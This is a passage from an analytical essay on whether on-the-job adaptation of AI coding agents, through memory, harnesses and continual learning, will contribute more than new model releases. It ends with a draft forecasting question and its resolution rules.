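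Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that on-the-job learning is necessary. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he said that large-scale training, together with learning inside the context window, "may just be enough" for AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses". He argued that a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read, and he sees lengthening the context window as an engineering problem. Patel objected that window sizes had hardly grown for two years and that users report worse results when a window is very full.

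They also disagreed about what coding shows. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not a top complaint about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the repository already works as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei thinks that supports his view, since the model can learn in one session what takes a new employee months.

If Amodei is right about coding, stored memory can help only a little, because the agent can read the project again. The finding that repository overviews don't raise the resolve rate fits this view. GitHub's test fits it less well, because developers merged more pull requests when the agent had memory. An agent may not be able to recover unwritten preferences and past decisions from the code, and most benchmarks don't test for them.

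Patel and Amodei have forecast when AI will learn continually, but not when adaptation will contribute more than new models. The two dates could differ, because an agent could gain continual learning and still improve mainly through new models. In December 2025, Patel predicted that laboratories would probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level could take another 5 to 10 years. Amodei said that there was a "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two.

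### Harness gains that later models absorb

Some engineers expect harness gains to be temporary. In its account of building a harness for long coding projects, Anthropic argues that each component reflects an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions "can quickly go stale as models improve". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early near what it took to be its context limit, so the harness cleared the context and passed a summary to a fresh session. Opus 4.5 rarely had this problem, and the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short "sprints".

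Other components stayed useful. Without a planning step, Opus 4.6 built applications with fewer features. A separate evaluator still found faults in work near the limit of what the model could do, but was no longer worth its cost on easier work. The engineer mostly judged the results by inspecting the applications, so the account shows that components can become unnecessary but doesn't measure how much they had contributed.

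New models can also make new harness gains possible. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter the output of its own tools. On BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, this raised accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. The improvement came from a change to the harness, but it relied on the model's skill at programming. If this happens often, little of the gain from old harness work will carry over to new models, but new harness work could still add a lot.

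Harnesses could become less important if future models build whatever tools they need, or if harness designers soon find the best available designs and then make little further progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider both possibilities but think harnesses will more likely remain important or become more so. Their data can't settle the question.

### When weight updates blur the line

If developers update weights continuously, the crossover may depend on how the updates are classified. Suppose a successor model would have added 4 points at the end of a quarter. A company could deliver the same improvement through about 440 updates, one every five hours, each adding less than 0.01 points. If the updates learned from live use, they would count as adaptation, and the company's gains from new models would fall to zero even though the product improved just as fast.

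Patel describes the opposite case, in which agents learn on the job and a central model later absorbs what they learned. Because that model would count as a successor, little of the improvement could be credited to adaptation even if adaptation produced most of the useful knowledge.

Training a model and a harness together causes a similar problem. *CoTrace* (2026) developed both in turn for command-line work. In mini-SWE-agent, the model trained on example solutions solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite, 10 points less than the starting model. The same trained model solved 35.0% in the harness developed with it. Whether the training counts as progress or a setback therefore depends on the test harness. A forecast about such systems should compare complete versions of the product and leave the split undefined unless the developer can test the model and harness separately.

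### A draft forecasting question

A forecasting question needs a result that outsiders can check. One possible question is "Will an adapted coding agent outperform its unadapted successor model before the end of 2028?"

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Resolve rate on at least 2,000 private tasks from projects on which the adapted agent has worked, with no network access and equal token budgets |
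| Adapted agent | The older model, with its harness, instructions and memory frozen on the day before the successor's release |
| Fresh agent | The successor in a fixed release of a public harness, with no memory or project instructions |
| Date | Both successors released from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, with results published by 31 March 2029 |
| Yes | The adapted agent scores higher against two successive releases of one model line, and the 95% interval for each difference excludes zero |
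| No | Somebody publishes a qualifying pair of tests, and no pair meets the condition for Yes |
| Void | Nobody publishes a qualifying pair of tests |

This comparison needs only two of the four scores. When the gain is averaged over both orders, adaptation's share minus the model's share equals the adapted older model's score minus the unadapted newer model's score. In the first invented grid, the shares were 7.5 and 12.5 and the scores were 50 and 55, so both differences are −5 points.

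A correct answer to the question could still be misleading. In the projection example, the adapted older model scores 5.9 points above its unadapted score when the successor arrives, while the successor adds 4 points. The correct answer is therefore Yes every quarter, even though all the long-run growth comes from new models.

However, a test of the minimum size would probably give a result of No. If the two agents disagree on 26% of tasks, as Liu and Han found for a change of model, a test with 2,000 tasks would detect a 1.9-point lead only about 37% of the time, and two tests in a row would both detect it about one time in seven. Detecting it reliably would take almost 6,000 tasks per test.

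The choice of public harness could also decide the result. A fault like OpenClaw's patch format would hold back the fresh agent and produce a Yes that had little to do with learning. Gundlach and colleagues found that model rankings often change between harnesses, and suggest either testing with the harness people will use in practice or running several and taking the best result. Taking the best of several public harnesses would be fairer here, if the organisers choose the harnesses before seeing any scores.

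Companies could influence the answer through their release schedules. If they released smaller upgrades more often, the adapted agent would beat each successor more easily, and if they replaced releases with continuous updates, the question could become void. Companies might also publish only favourable results, so the organisers should require participants to register each test before the successor comes out.

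Requiring all four scores would make the answer much more informative. If the adapted agent won but the successor gained little from the same notes, the agent was probably relearning much the same things after each release. If the successor gained at least as much as the older model, and the gain grew over several releases, that would be evidence of a rising ceiling, which adaptation needs to drive long-run growth.
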